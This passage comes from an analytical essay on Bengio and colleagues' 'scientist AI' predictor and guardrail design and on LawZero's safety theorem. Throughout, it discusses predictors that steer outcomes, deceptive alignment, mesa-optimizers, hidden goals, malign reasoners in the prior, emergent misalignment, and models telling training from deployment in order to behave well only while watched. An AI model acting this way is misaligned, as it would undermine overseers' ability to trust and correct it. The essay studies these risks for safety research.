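q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Suppose a ministry asks whether petrol stations will run dry over the weekend. If the published probability is below 50 percent, drivers buy as usual and the chance of a shortage is 5 percent. If it is 50 percent or more, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the chance is 80 percent. The scaffold tries 30 percent and gets back 5, then tries 60 percent and gets back 80. Both fail the check, since only 5 and 80 percent match the chance of a shortage that publishing them would produce.

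The predictor has answered every question correctly and plays no part in choosing which answer to publish. The scaffold chooses either 5 percent or 80 percent, and Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit. One example is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which here means publishing 5 percent.

Whoever writes the criterion is deciding what should happen. Few people would object to avoiding a petrol shortage, but if two consistent election forecasts each helped a different candidate, it's hard to see what neutral criterion could choose between them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* rejects the search for such equilibria and argues that institutions should stay continuously involved instead.

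Sometimes no consistent answer exists. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Any forecast up to 70 percent therefore leads to a risk of 90 percent, and any higher forecast leads to a risk of 20 percent. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could release the number that comes closest to passing the check. Here that number is 70 percent, which is 20 points below the resulting risk. With that forecast, the patients get no extra care, so more of them die than with a higher one.

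The suggestion is optional, and the criteria allow a scaffold to prioritize safety. It would be better to ask what the risk is with and without extra care, and to show the doctors both answers. But the example shows that consistency and usefulness can conflict, so someone has to examine such cases before the code runs unattended.

### Older remedies and scoring rules

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, tried to remove the answer's influence altogether. One proposal is to have the oracle predict what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. In the intensive care unit, it would report a 90 percent risk. That number would lead the doctors to give extra care, which would make it false. Users must therefore remember that the prediction assumes nobody reads it, and the world it describes becomes stranger as people come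 to depend on the oracle. A scientist AI can answer the same question through an intervention in which the scaffold withholds the answer.

A related proposal is to erase a small share of answers at random before anyone sees them, and to score the oracle only on those. Influencing readers then can't improve its score, because no one reads the scored answers. But if the system erases 1 percent of answers, only that 1 percent provides a training signal. People who rely on the oracle may also react to a missing answer by waiting or asking again, which itself changes the outcome.

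Other researchers have kept scoring forecasts on real outcomes and looked for better scoring rules. They start from proper scoring rules, such as the log loss, which give honest forecasts the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when it does, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the outcome probabilities it leads to. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design a rule that makes the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Such a rule has to reward precision exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a network trained on it might predict badly where precision is rewarded less. With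 three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no outcomes in a model that includes audits.

Suppose the hospital asks for the risk with and without extra care but scores only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, the outcome is easier to predict without extra care, with an average log loss of 0.33 compared with 0.50. A predictor can therefore score better by making extra care look useless. Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the hospital towards the more predictable option then brings no advantage, because it raises every predictor's score equally. Hudson proved that honest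 answers are an equilibrium under this rule and that the decision maker ends up with the best option, assuming that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In small experiments, training on this score could also remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

These results all concern a forecaster that raises its score by any available route, including by influencing the world. They show what could go wrong if consequence invariance failed, but they don't apply directly to a predictor trained on fixed records. One result by Oesterheld and colleagues supports the design. If each round of training holds the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then under suitable conditions the forecast settles at a fixed point without favoring more predictable fixed points. The ban on sending a training signal back through released answers has the same effect.

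### How consequences could get back in

A predictor that is never retrained soon becomes outdated, so Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed consequences of released answers to a larger dataset for the next training run, where they count as ordinary records. Each training run then follows the rule, but the predictor may still drift from one run to the next. Suppose the newspaper prints the frequency of bank runs that followed its previous forecast. If it starts at 50 percent, its forecasts fall to 47.6, then 44.6, and eventually approach 10. If it starts at 70 percent, they rise to 71.8, then 73.8, and approach 90. In the second case, the newspaper helps cause the bank runs it forecasts, although nobody rewarded it for them.

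Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run gains nothing from influencing future data, which addresses the incentive but not the drift. Treating answers as interventions should help more. If the records state which forecast came before each outcome, the predictor can learn how depositors respond to different forecasts, and the scaffold can detect that 10 percent would also be accurate. But the records cover only forecasts that the system has released. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that there is a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They also found that retraining on data distorted by earlier predictions can improve the guarantees.

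Developers could also make a predictor's answers depend on their effects by choosing between whole designs. Hudson lists economic competition as one way predictors could come to steer outcomes even if no training signal passes through the effects of their predictions. Suppose a company tests two systems, one that prints 10 percent for the bank and one that prints 97 percent. If the company judges them by how accurate their forecasts turn out to be, the second has the lower loss, so the company keeps the system that causes runs.

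Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting systems by their results within a project, but customers can still do so and will naturally prefer the supplier whose forecasts come true. The rule also makes testing awkward, because a record of real forecasts is the most convincing evidence of accuracy, but rejecting a system over a bad record is a form of selection by results. Sealed forecasts would avoid much of this problem. If nobody reads or acts on a forecast until the outcome is known, developers can score it without rewarding influence, much as in the proposal to erase answers.

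Finally, outsiders would have trouble confirming that a system has the property. In the random walk, the steering predictor's forecasts are all accurate, so its track record doesn't reveal the steering. To detect it, a tester would have to find a shuffle that moves the target and then compare the answers to mirrored questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that invariance is a strong requirement and hard to test or certify from behaviour alone, and that they may eventually want a weaker version.

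They expect instead to build the property into the objective, for instance by including questions about mirrored outcomes equally often in training. An auditor could check that by reading the training code. The same condition looks much harder to meet for the updates. "Left" and "right" are used differently in the training data, so an ordinary network will learn about one a little faster than the other, and its updates won't be exactly symmetric even if nobody cares which way the counter moves.

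## Whether a unique correct answer rules out hidden goals

Consequence invariance keeps training from rewarding a predictor for influencing events, but a network could still acquire a goal by accident. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that such a goal could not affect the network's answers, because each question has exactly one correct answer. The argument holds only for a perfectly trained network, so in 2026 Bengio and colleagues added a theorem about networks that still make errors.

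### One answer per question

Suppose a company rewards an AI assistant according to how much users like the hotels it recommends. If a user would like two hotels equally, the assistant earns the same reward for recommending either. It could always recommend the one its developer owns without losing any reward. Bengio and colleagues point out that reward maximisation can lead to any one of several policies that earn equal reward.

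A predictor with the minimum possible loss cannot choose its answers to serve a goal, because the loss reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the posterior. Suppose the posterior probability that the user will like the first hotel is 80 percent. If the network reported 90 percent to bring its developer more guests, its average log loss on such questions would be 0.044 above the minimum.

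Bengio and colleagues describe an exception to their 2025 argument. A conditional probability is a fraction with the probability of the context in the denominator. If the context is impossible, such as a coin landing both heads and tails on the same toss, the fraction is zero divided by zero. Every answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, and a hidden goal could determine which one the user gets. Very improbable contexts cause a similar problem. If a context has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the right answer is 20 percent, an error of only 5 × 10⁻¹³ in the numerator changes the answer to 70 percent. The proposed remedy is a guardrail that rejects contradictory questions and those with a premise below some small probability, but it could also block legitimate questions about unprecedented disasters.

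A system with a single best answer isn't necessarily neutral. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning also has a unique solution, and if the reward measures profit, that solution is a policy that pursues profit. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that the unique answer itself serves no goal. Bengio and colleagues include this in the assumptions of their 2026 safety case, which requires the prior and the data to be purely a matter of evidence. They acknowledge that someone could in principle engineer either one so that even a faithfully computed posterior would steer events.

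### Networks that fall short of the best answer

The uniqueness argument applies only in the limit of perfect training, and no real network reaches zero loss. Reporting 81 percent when the correct probability is 80 percent raises the average log loss by only 0.0003, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary errors of a large network. A predictor could shift thousands of answers by a percentage point each and look like any other slightly inaccurate model.

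The 2026 paper includes a version of this limit argument. If the predictor's answers converge to the posterior, the guarded system's behaviour converges to what it would be with the exact posterior. The system is then safe in the limit, provided that it would be safe with the exact posterior and the same guardrail.

That condition may not hold, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and many small risks can add up. If 1,000 released answers each raised the natural logarithm of the odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects added up, the total increase of 10 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that designers must check or assume the condition for each kind of harm and each deployment.

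Even if the condition holds, the limit argument doesn't cover any network that people could train. Training might produce a dangerous predictor before it reaches the posterior, and developers might stop at that point. The main theorem of 2026 is meant to cover every step of training.

### What counts as a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues look for the effect a goal would have, rather than trying to detect the goal inside a network. A goal would reliably bring about an outcome that aimless behaviour would almost never produce. The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They compare the probability of H when the scaffold releases the predictor's answers through the guardrail with its probability when the scaffold withholds every answer. Both probabilities come from the posterior, not from the unknown truth.

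The measure of risk is the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. Suppose H has a chance of one in a million if the scaffold withholds everything, and one in 100,000 if it releases the predictor's answers. The odds grow about tenfold, and the log-odds rise by 2.3. A predictor is dangerous if the increase exceeds a threshold, A_safe, that the designers choose. With a threshold of 1, the odds may grow by a factor of up to about 2.7, so this predictor would be dangerous. A lower threshold is stricter, but it classes more predictors as dangerous, which makes it harder to prove that dangerous predictors are rare.

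The definition of a dangerous network treats a hidden planner and an unlucky pattern of ordinary errors alike, so nobody has to settle whether a network really has a goal. But a network whose goal never leads to the specified harm, H, doesn't count as dangerous. The theorem therefore limits the chance of H but doesn't establish that the predictor is free of goals.

The safety argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated mistakes. If wrongly approving a single recipe for a nerve agent is enough to cause harm, a predictor can be dangerous without such coordination, and dangerous predictors may be common.

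### The safety theorem

Nearly all networks with random parameters give useless answers, so comparing a trained predictor with all of them would reveal little. Bengio and colleagues instead divide the range of possible losses into bands of equal width and compare predictors within the same band, whose answers are about equally far from the posterior overall. Two numbers describe the danger:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random.
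- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

According to the theorem, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is never more than C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of dangerous predictors and B a loss band. Let ν₀ be the probability distribution over predictors before training, and ν_t the distribution after t steps. Every predictor falls into exactly one band, so

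ν_t(A) = Σ ν_t(A | B) × ν_t(B)

where the sum runs over all bands. By the definition of C_bad, the dangerous fraction ν_t(A | B) is at most C_bad × ν₀(A | B). By the definition of R_shell, ν₀(A | B) is at most R_shell. Therefore

ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ ν_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell

because the probabilities of the bands add up to one. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the theorem algebraic once the reader grants a limit on C_bad. They also assume that training never produces a kind of predictor that had zero probability at the start.

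If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which provides no information because every probability is at most 1.

The formal requirement that C_bad be finite excludes very little. A fraction of one in a billion can grow at most a billionfold before it reaches 100 percent, so with a limited number of bands some finite C_bad nearly always exists. Even a training process that always produced dangerous predictors could meet the requirement, but the resulting bound would be 1 or more. The size of C_bad is therefore what matters, and a factor of 10⁹ need not come from one extreme effect. If training favoured 30 properties of a network, each of which doubled the dangerous fraction, the fraction would grow by about that factor.

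Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, through properties that influence its updates, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss. For example, suppose one in a billion predictors in a band is dangerous, but one in a million of those with a certain curvature is. Training that happened to favour that curvature could raise the dangerous fraction 1,000-fold. The 2026 paper argues that such coincidences should carry only limited information about any particular harm. This is plausible, but removing a deliberate signal doesn't limit how strong accidental ones can be.

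R_shell is no easier to determine. For a low-loss band, it describes random networks that are as accurate as trained ones, which nobody will ever find by drawing parameters at random. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither number is directly computable, and that a search for dangerous predictors could refute a claimed value of R_shell but not confirm one. R_shell also depends on the condition from the limit argument. If the exact posterior were dangerous behind the guardrail, most predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell could be close to 1.

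### Ten thousand errors or one

The argument for a small R_shell is that many errors are unlikely to line up by chance. In a November 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated this with Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, chance of playing a winning game. He proposed using the logarithm of such a number as a score for agency. Here the score is about 664 bits, roughly the information needed to pick out the winning play. Predictors with a high score would then take up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

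The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were well at the start. To cause it, the chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the predictor would have to misjudge 100 critical replies per user as safe, for a total of 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues note that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, however their errors arise.

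The caveat matters because the same internal features contribute to many of a neural network's answers, so the answers aren't independent. Suppose 1 percent of the predictors in a band have a feature that treats a warm, reassuring tone as a sign of safety, and that this feature alone makes all 10,000 replies look safe. The fraction of dangerous predictors is then about 1 percent, however many replies the harm requires.

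| What one accident affects | Accidents needed | Fraction of predictors, at 1 percent per accident |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| All critical replies to one user | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| All critical replies to half of the users | 2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Every critical reply | 1 | 10⁻² |

The number of independent accidents therefore matters far more than the number of errors. If R_shell is 1 percent, training would only have to increase the dangerous fraction a hundredfold to make the bound useless.

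The Go example has the same weakness. A strong Go program finds 100 good moves because one trained network chooses them all, not because it gets lucky 100 separate times. That network exists because training rewarded winning, and Bengio argues that the predictor gets no such reward for causing harm. But a shared feature can also develop because it is useful for something else. For example, a reassuring tone may be a real sign of safety in most conversations, in which case training would strengthen the feature because it improves predictions.

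The 2026 paper partly allows for this. Its formal version counts the "effective number of independent" deviations that a harm requires, which would be close to one in this example. Bengio and colleagues also argue that errors across many outputs would raise the loss and so move the predictor to a different band. This is a fair reply if the feature is crude and lowers every estimate of harm. But a feature that misleads the predictor only in the conversations that matter would raise the loss much less. It would also have to be more specific, so fewer than 1 percent of predictors might have it. The objection removes the main reason for expecting numbers as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, though it doesn't refute the theorem.

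### The geometry of rare errors

Bengio and colleagues also give a geometric argument that doesn't multiply the probabilities of separate errors. They represent each predictor as a point in a space with roughly one dimension per question, positioned by how its answers deviate from the posterior. In the simplest case, the predictors in a band are spread evenly over a sphere centred on the posterior, and only a few dimensions matter for a given harm. When there are very many dimensions, any few of them account for only a little of a random point's distance from the centre.

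Let d be the number of dimensions and m the number that matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of the squared distance lies in those m dimensions. If the harm requires a larger share v, the fraction of predictors that reach it is at most

exp(−(d/2) × D)

where D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d)).

For example, if 10 out of 1,000 dimensions matter, the average share is 1 percent. If the harm requires a share of 10 percent, D is about 0.144, and the fraction of dangerous predictors is below 10⁻³¹. With 100 out of 10,000 dimensions, the percentages are the same, but the fraction falls below 10⁻³¹³.

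The full bound corrects for the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm, any bias in the random starting networks, and the effect of training. With 1,000 patterns, unbiased starting networks and an increase of 10⁹ through training, a fraction of 10⁻³¹ becomes 10⁻¹⁹. That is still very small, whereas the same increase from training would make the bound useless if R_shell were 10⁻⁹. The starting bias may even help, because designers can start the network with answers near 50 percent, and overlooking a danger requires a harm estimate close to zero.

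But real loss bands aren't spheres. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail if the errors that matter for harm lie along flat directions of the loss, in which a predictor's answers can change a lot while its loss hardly changes. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 dimensions, errors in the 10 dangerous dimensions can be ten times as large as other errors for the same loss. This stretches the sphere tenfold in those directions and raises their average share of the squared distance from 1 percent to about 50 percent. The harm requires a share of 10 percent, which was almost impossible on the sphere but is now common.

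Such flat directions are quite likely, because the loss is an average over a huge number of questions. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training. Suppose that share is 1 percent, and 10,000 out of every billion safety questions concern dangerous conversations. If the risk is 10 percent under the posterior on each of these questions and the predictor reports 0.1 percent, the extra log loss on each is 0.37. The average over all of training rises by only 0.37 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or about 0.00000004. Asking more questions about the dangerous conversations would make these errors add more to the average loss, but the designers would have to know which conversations those are.

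The number of dimensions is also uncertain. A network with a billion parameters can't adjust a trillion answers separately, so the space of errors it can make has far fewer dimensions than there are questions. The 2026 paper allows for a smaller effective number but doesn't estimate it for a real network. In the chatbot example, which is an extreme case, the shared feature moves 10,000 answers together along a single direction.

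### What LawZero claims for the result

LawZero's press release describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. It also accurately calls the paper a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. But "extremely" goes beyond the evidence, because the chance depends on R_shell and C_bad, and the paper argues that both are small without estimating either for a real network.

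LawZero also claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. The theorem doesn't show this, because its bound is the same for a barely trained predictor as for a very accurate one. The limit argument supports the claim better, since a predictor that comes close enough to a safe posterior is also safe. But it doesn't show that every improvement in accuracy makes the predictor safer. A predictor could become more accurate on average while its few remaining errors were concentrated on the questions where they do the most harm.

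## How goals could still arise inside the system

A process that coordinates many of the predictor's errors could arise in the predictor's training, in the component that proposes explanations, in a theory that contains reasoning beings, or in the predictor's models of people.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good network parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer chose its shape, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

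Training can produce a network that runs its own search for outputs that meet some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective worked during training but may differ from the loss. They compare this to evolution, which selected for leaving offspring but produced brains with their own goals, so some people decide not to have children. A mismatch between the objective and the loss may not show until conditions change, as with the video game agent that ignored the coin after researchers moved it.

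A predictor could go wrong in a similar way. During training the records are fixed, so the objectives "describe the records correctly" and "make the answers and the records agree" lead to the same answers. After release, a network with the second objective could also make them agree by influencing the events being recorded.

A capable predictor will probably learn some kind of search. To forecast which route a delivery driver will take, it may have to compare several routes and find the quickest. That search uses the driver's objective, and the next question may involve a different one. Choosing its own answers to serve a lasting objective would be a further step, which training on fixed data doesn't directly reward. But Hubinger and colleagues describe a case, called deceptive alignment, in which the loss would not correct such an objective, because the network does well on the training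 objective only as a means to its own. They also considered the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers (trained networks that themselves optimize for an objective) to be very poorly understood.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that a harmful inner optimizer would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, which their safety bound treats like any other dangerous pattern of errors. The design also includes two obstacles to such an optimizer, though they do not try to prove that inner optimizers are impossible.

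The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time. However, a fixed rule such as "rate this kind of program as safe" needs no memory, because every copy of the network has the same parameters. The guardrail may also include earlier queries in the context, which restores some of the memory that the design removes.

The other obstacle is consistency. Suppose the predictor falsely puts the risk that a program opens a security hole at 0.1 percent. The Explainer then proposes the statement "The program passes user input to the database unchecked". Suppose the predictor gives this statement a 20 percent probability, and puts the risk at 30 percent if it is true and 0.1 percent if it is false. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 6 percent, and training penalises the mismatch with the original 0.1 percent. To keep the false estimate without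 a penalty, the network would also have to distort its answers about databases, which many other records constrain. This check works only if the Explainer proposes a statement that exposes the problem.

### A component with something to optimise

It is easier to imagine the Explainer acquiring a goal than the predictor doing so, because training rewards the Explainer for finding useful hypotheses. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested training a generator to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in an answer. This would reward the generator for making the predictor more confident, even when that doesn't make it more accurate.

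The reply relies on the predictor to assess statements neutrally, so it should give false ones a low probability. The 2025 plan also requires the statements in an explanation to be probable together, which penalises arguments whose parts are inconsistent with each other.

This protects against false arguments better than against selective ones. Suppose the correct harm estimate for an action is 5 percent, but the predictor's estimate varies with the statements it uses, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Averaging over randomly chosen sets of statements gives about 5 percent. If the Explainer instead picked the most reassuring of 100 sets, the estimate would average about 2.5 percent, even if every statement in the chosen set were true, and the action would pass a guardrail that blocks anything above 3 percent.

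This could happen only if the Explainer favored reassuring sets of explanations and the predictor were inexact. Any real predictor is inexact, so the protection depends partly on how the Explainer is trained. Operators could reduce the risk by using several Explainers, including one that looks for alarming explanations.

### Theories that contain reasoners

A predictor that computes the posterior perfectly could still give false answers if the posterior favours the wrong kind of theory. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, raised this concern about the universal prior, which covers all computer programs and favours short ones. A short program could describe a simple world in which intelligent beings develop. If those beings worked out that someone was using their world's output to make predictions, they could match the known data exactly and then give false answers to a question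 that mattered to them.

Suppose an honest theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, and a theory with such reasoners takes 995. If the prior probability halves with each additional bit, the second theory starts out 32 times as probable as the first. If both fit the data equally well, that ratio doesn't change, and the second theory has about 97 percent of the posterior probability. Suppose the honest theory then gives a 40 percent risk that a new program will cause a disaster, and the reasoners' theory gives 0.1 percent. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is only 1.3 percent.

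The theory that a compound turns deadly at New Year needs extra bits to specify its exception. The reasoners' theory may not need extra bits, because the deception follows from the reasoners' goals. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that such a program would be shorter than an honest theory, which nobody has shown.

Bengio and colleagues' best answer, given in the 2025 paper, is that theories would be at a great disadvantage if they needed more computation than is necessary to explain the data. Simulating a world full of thinking beings would take far more computation than is needed to predict the weather. This makes the scenario remote for a real system, but the problem remains for the ideal posterior, because the 2026 paper's example of a neutral prior favours short descriptions without penalising computation.

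Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that mechanisms capable of sustaining a difficult harmful plan should occupy a small part of a broad prior, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. But a description-length prior gives shorter programs more weight, so a few short ones can outweigh a huge number of long ones. And a simple process can produce coordinated behaviour, as evolution did.

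The remaining answers concern theories in which a malicious agent exists in our own world. The posterior can model such an agent without being one. If such a theory became dominant, operators could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The predictor would also predict that the agent would do harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

This works for a theory about a hidden hacker, but not for Christiano's reasoners, which deceive by making the risk look small. In the example, a guardrail that used the most alarming plausible theory would still return 40 percent if it counted a theory with a posterior of 3 percent as plausible. The safety bound doesn't help, because it measures harm using the same posterior that the reasoners have distorted.

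### Modelling an agent and behaving like one

To forecast a fraudster's next email, a predictor has to represent what the fraudster wants and which lies might work. Some critics doubt that the design can keep this representation separate from the network's own behaviour. They argue that a useful system would be hard to train without human text, and that training on human text again produces an AI that can play a malicious character.

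Contextualization is meant to keep the predictor from imitating the people who wrote its training text. The predictor learns that a certain person wrote a threatening email and never has to continue the email as if it were that person. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that approximates the posterior well should be able to reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. It can therefore still simulate a malicious character, and the design changes only how a user can request the simulation.

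*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that training a language model to act can make it worse at predicting. It compared base models with versions trained on human feedback. The trained versions were better at writing long, coherent answers but worse at predicting the next word of arbitrary documents. The paper suggests that the trained models follow an "implicit blueprint", which keeps a long answer on course by restricting randomness. A model following a blueprint for a five-step answer, for example, has to rule out continuations that a good predictor of internet text would give some probability.

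Bengio and colleagues cite this study to support their distinction between predicting and acting. It shows that a model can lose predictive ability when it learns to act, but this is little evidence about whether a very good predictor would start to act.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes predicting an environment from acting well in it. A weather emulator can simulate the atmosphere without a planner, while acting well in a simulated environment requires exploration, a specified reward and search in addition to the simulation. This supports the claim that an accurate world model need not be an agent. It also suggests that a world model that predicts the results of actions leaves less for a planner to learn.

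Researchers can measure prediction and action separately in the same network. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses 710 decision points from simulated household tasks. At each one, it measures how strongly a model favors the true next observation over a mismatched one, and records which actions the model chooses. Researchers could use a similar test to check whether a scientist AI's predictor develops stable preferences between actions as its forecasts improve.

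### When narrow training has broad effects

Experiments on existing models show that training on one behaviour can change many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty raised the honesty score to as much as 79.4 percent, but the rate of misaligned answers stayed above 20 percent.

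Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how misalignment spreads beyond the training task. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated test questions. Activity recorded before fine-tuning could also predict how well aligned particular answers would be afterwards. For one narrow task, the researchers varied the learning schedule to look for a network that learned the task equally well but became less misaligned on other questions. They found no strong example.

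That last result fits poorly with the 2026 safety argument, according to which dangerous predictors should be rare among those with similar loss. Even if safer alternatives existed in this experiment, training did not lead to them. The comparison is loose, however, because training rewarded bad behaviour, whereas a scientist AI would treat bad financial advice as a record to explain. The experiments are better evidence that a network's errors can be strongly correlated.

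Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, although its cause remains contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to repair the model almost immediately, largely because of differences in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and aligned again. Broad effects are therefore fairly well established, but the experiments don't show that narrow training gives a model a lasting goal.

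### Detecting signs of training

A network with a hidden goal would benefit from telling training apart from deployment, because it could then behave well only while training could still change it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) studied one possible clue: changes to activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Dropout, which some developers use during training, sets a random share of activations to zero and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. At a rate of 20 percent, the rest are multiplied by 1.25. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each activation.

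The LawZero researchers tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80 percent of the time, and most were always right. The researchers also asked simple questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would have scored 50 percent on these questions, but the models scored above 95 percent at the strengths used in the later tests.

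Given only one sentence and nothing to compare it with, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6 percent of the time when there was none. At the highest strengths, most models reported dropout at least 66 percent of the time and noise at least 95.9 percent. Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became steadily better at it as both disturbances got stronger. Qwen3-32B strongly tended to answer "dropout", so it correctly named the strongest noise only 14.5 percent of the time. When the choices were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified noise 86.7 percent of the time.

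The models' documentation doesn't mention training with either disturbance, so the models had probably not learned the connection by experiencing it. Olmo3.1-32B could already locate a disturbance better than chance after pretraining, before any training on human preferences, so a predictor trained from scratch might also develop this ability. The experiments show that models can detect a possible sign of training, but they don't show that models use it to change their behaviour.

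The finding also matters for an idea in LawZero's 2026 safety paper, which suggests that controlled noise might keep training from concentrating on dangerous predictors. If engineers added that noise to the activations during training and switched it off after release, they could give the network a way to distinguish training from deployment. They could avoid this by using the same noise in both, or by adding it to the parameter updates instead.

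### Whether understanding requires acting

Critics also object that a successful scientist AI would face the same alignment problems as an agent. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the system might answer with a plan that includes building an autonomous AI to do the research. The safety theorem doesn't cover such an agent, and the guardrail would stop it only if the designers had specified the relevant harm. The 2025 paper also warns that asking for plans can bring back some of the risks of reward maximisation, because the plans most likely to succeed may be the ones an agent pursuing the goal would choose.

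A more fundamental objection is that a passive system can't learn what causes what. Two things may occur together because one causes the other, because both have a common cause, or because of how someone selected the data. On this view, the design relies on conditional probabilities, which describe only associations, and gives up training that lets an AI discover new causes by acting.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. The drug lowers the risk of death from 40 to 30 percent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 percent in mild ones. In the hospital's records, 25 percent of treated patients die, compared with 16 percent of untreated patients, so the drug looks harmful. But if everyone received it, 17.5 percent of all patients would die, compared with 25 percent if no one did.

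A predictor can work out whether the drug helps or harms without treating anyone if the records include the severity of each case, or if they include a trial that assigned the drug at random. Bengio and colleagues plan to train on such studies, rule out causes that come later than their effects, and train the predictor to answer questions about interventions as well as associations. The design is therefore not purely associative, contrary to the objection. But the objection still holds where the records omit severity and nobody has run a trial. The data may then fit both a harmful drug and a helpful one, and an honest predictor should remain uncertain.

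Someone has to run each experiment, and the predictor can learn from the results only in a later training run. Letting the predictor choose its own experiments and rewarding it for what they achieve would be quicker, so a company in a hurry may prefer that. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would again push it towards having goals, which their design is meant to prevent.

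## Estimating harm and blocking dangerous actions

A predictor that never acts can be used to check an AI agent's actions. LawZero's researchers propose that when an agent suggests an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause a specified harm, and ordinary code blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose an agent that manages a farm proposes giving an animal a new compound, the specified harm is that the animal falls ill, and the threshold is 5 percent. The code would allow the action if the estimate were 2 percent and block it if the estimate were 8 percent.

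The guardrail checks each action while the system is running. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues argued for this because nobody can test an AI in advance on every situation it might meet, and judging one action in one situation is more manageable. The agent doesn't have to be trustworthy, so safety depends on the harm estimate and the threshold for blocking an action.

### Why the average can mislead

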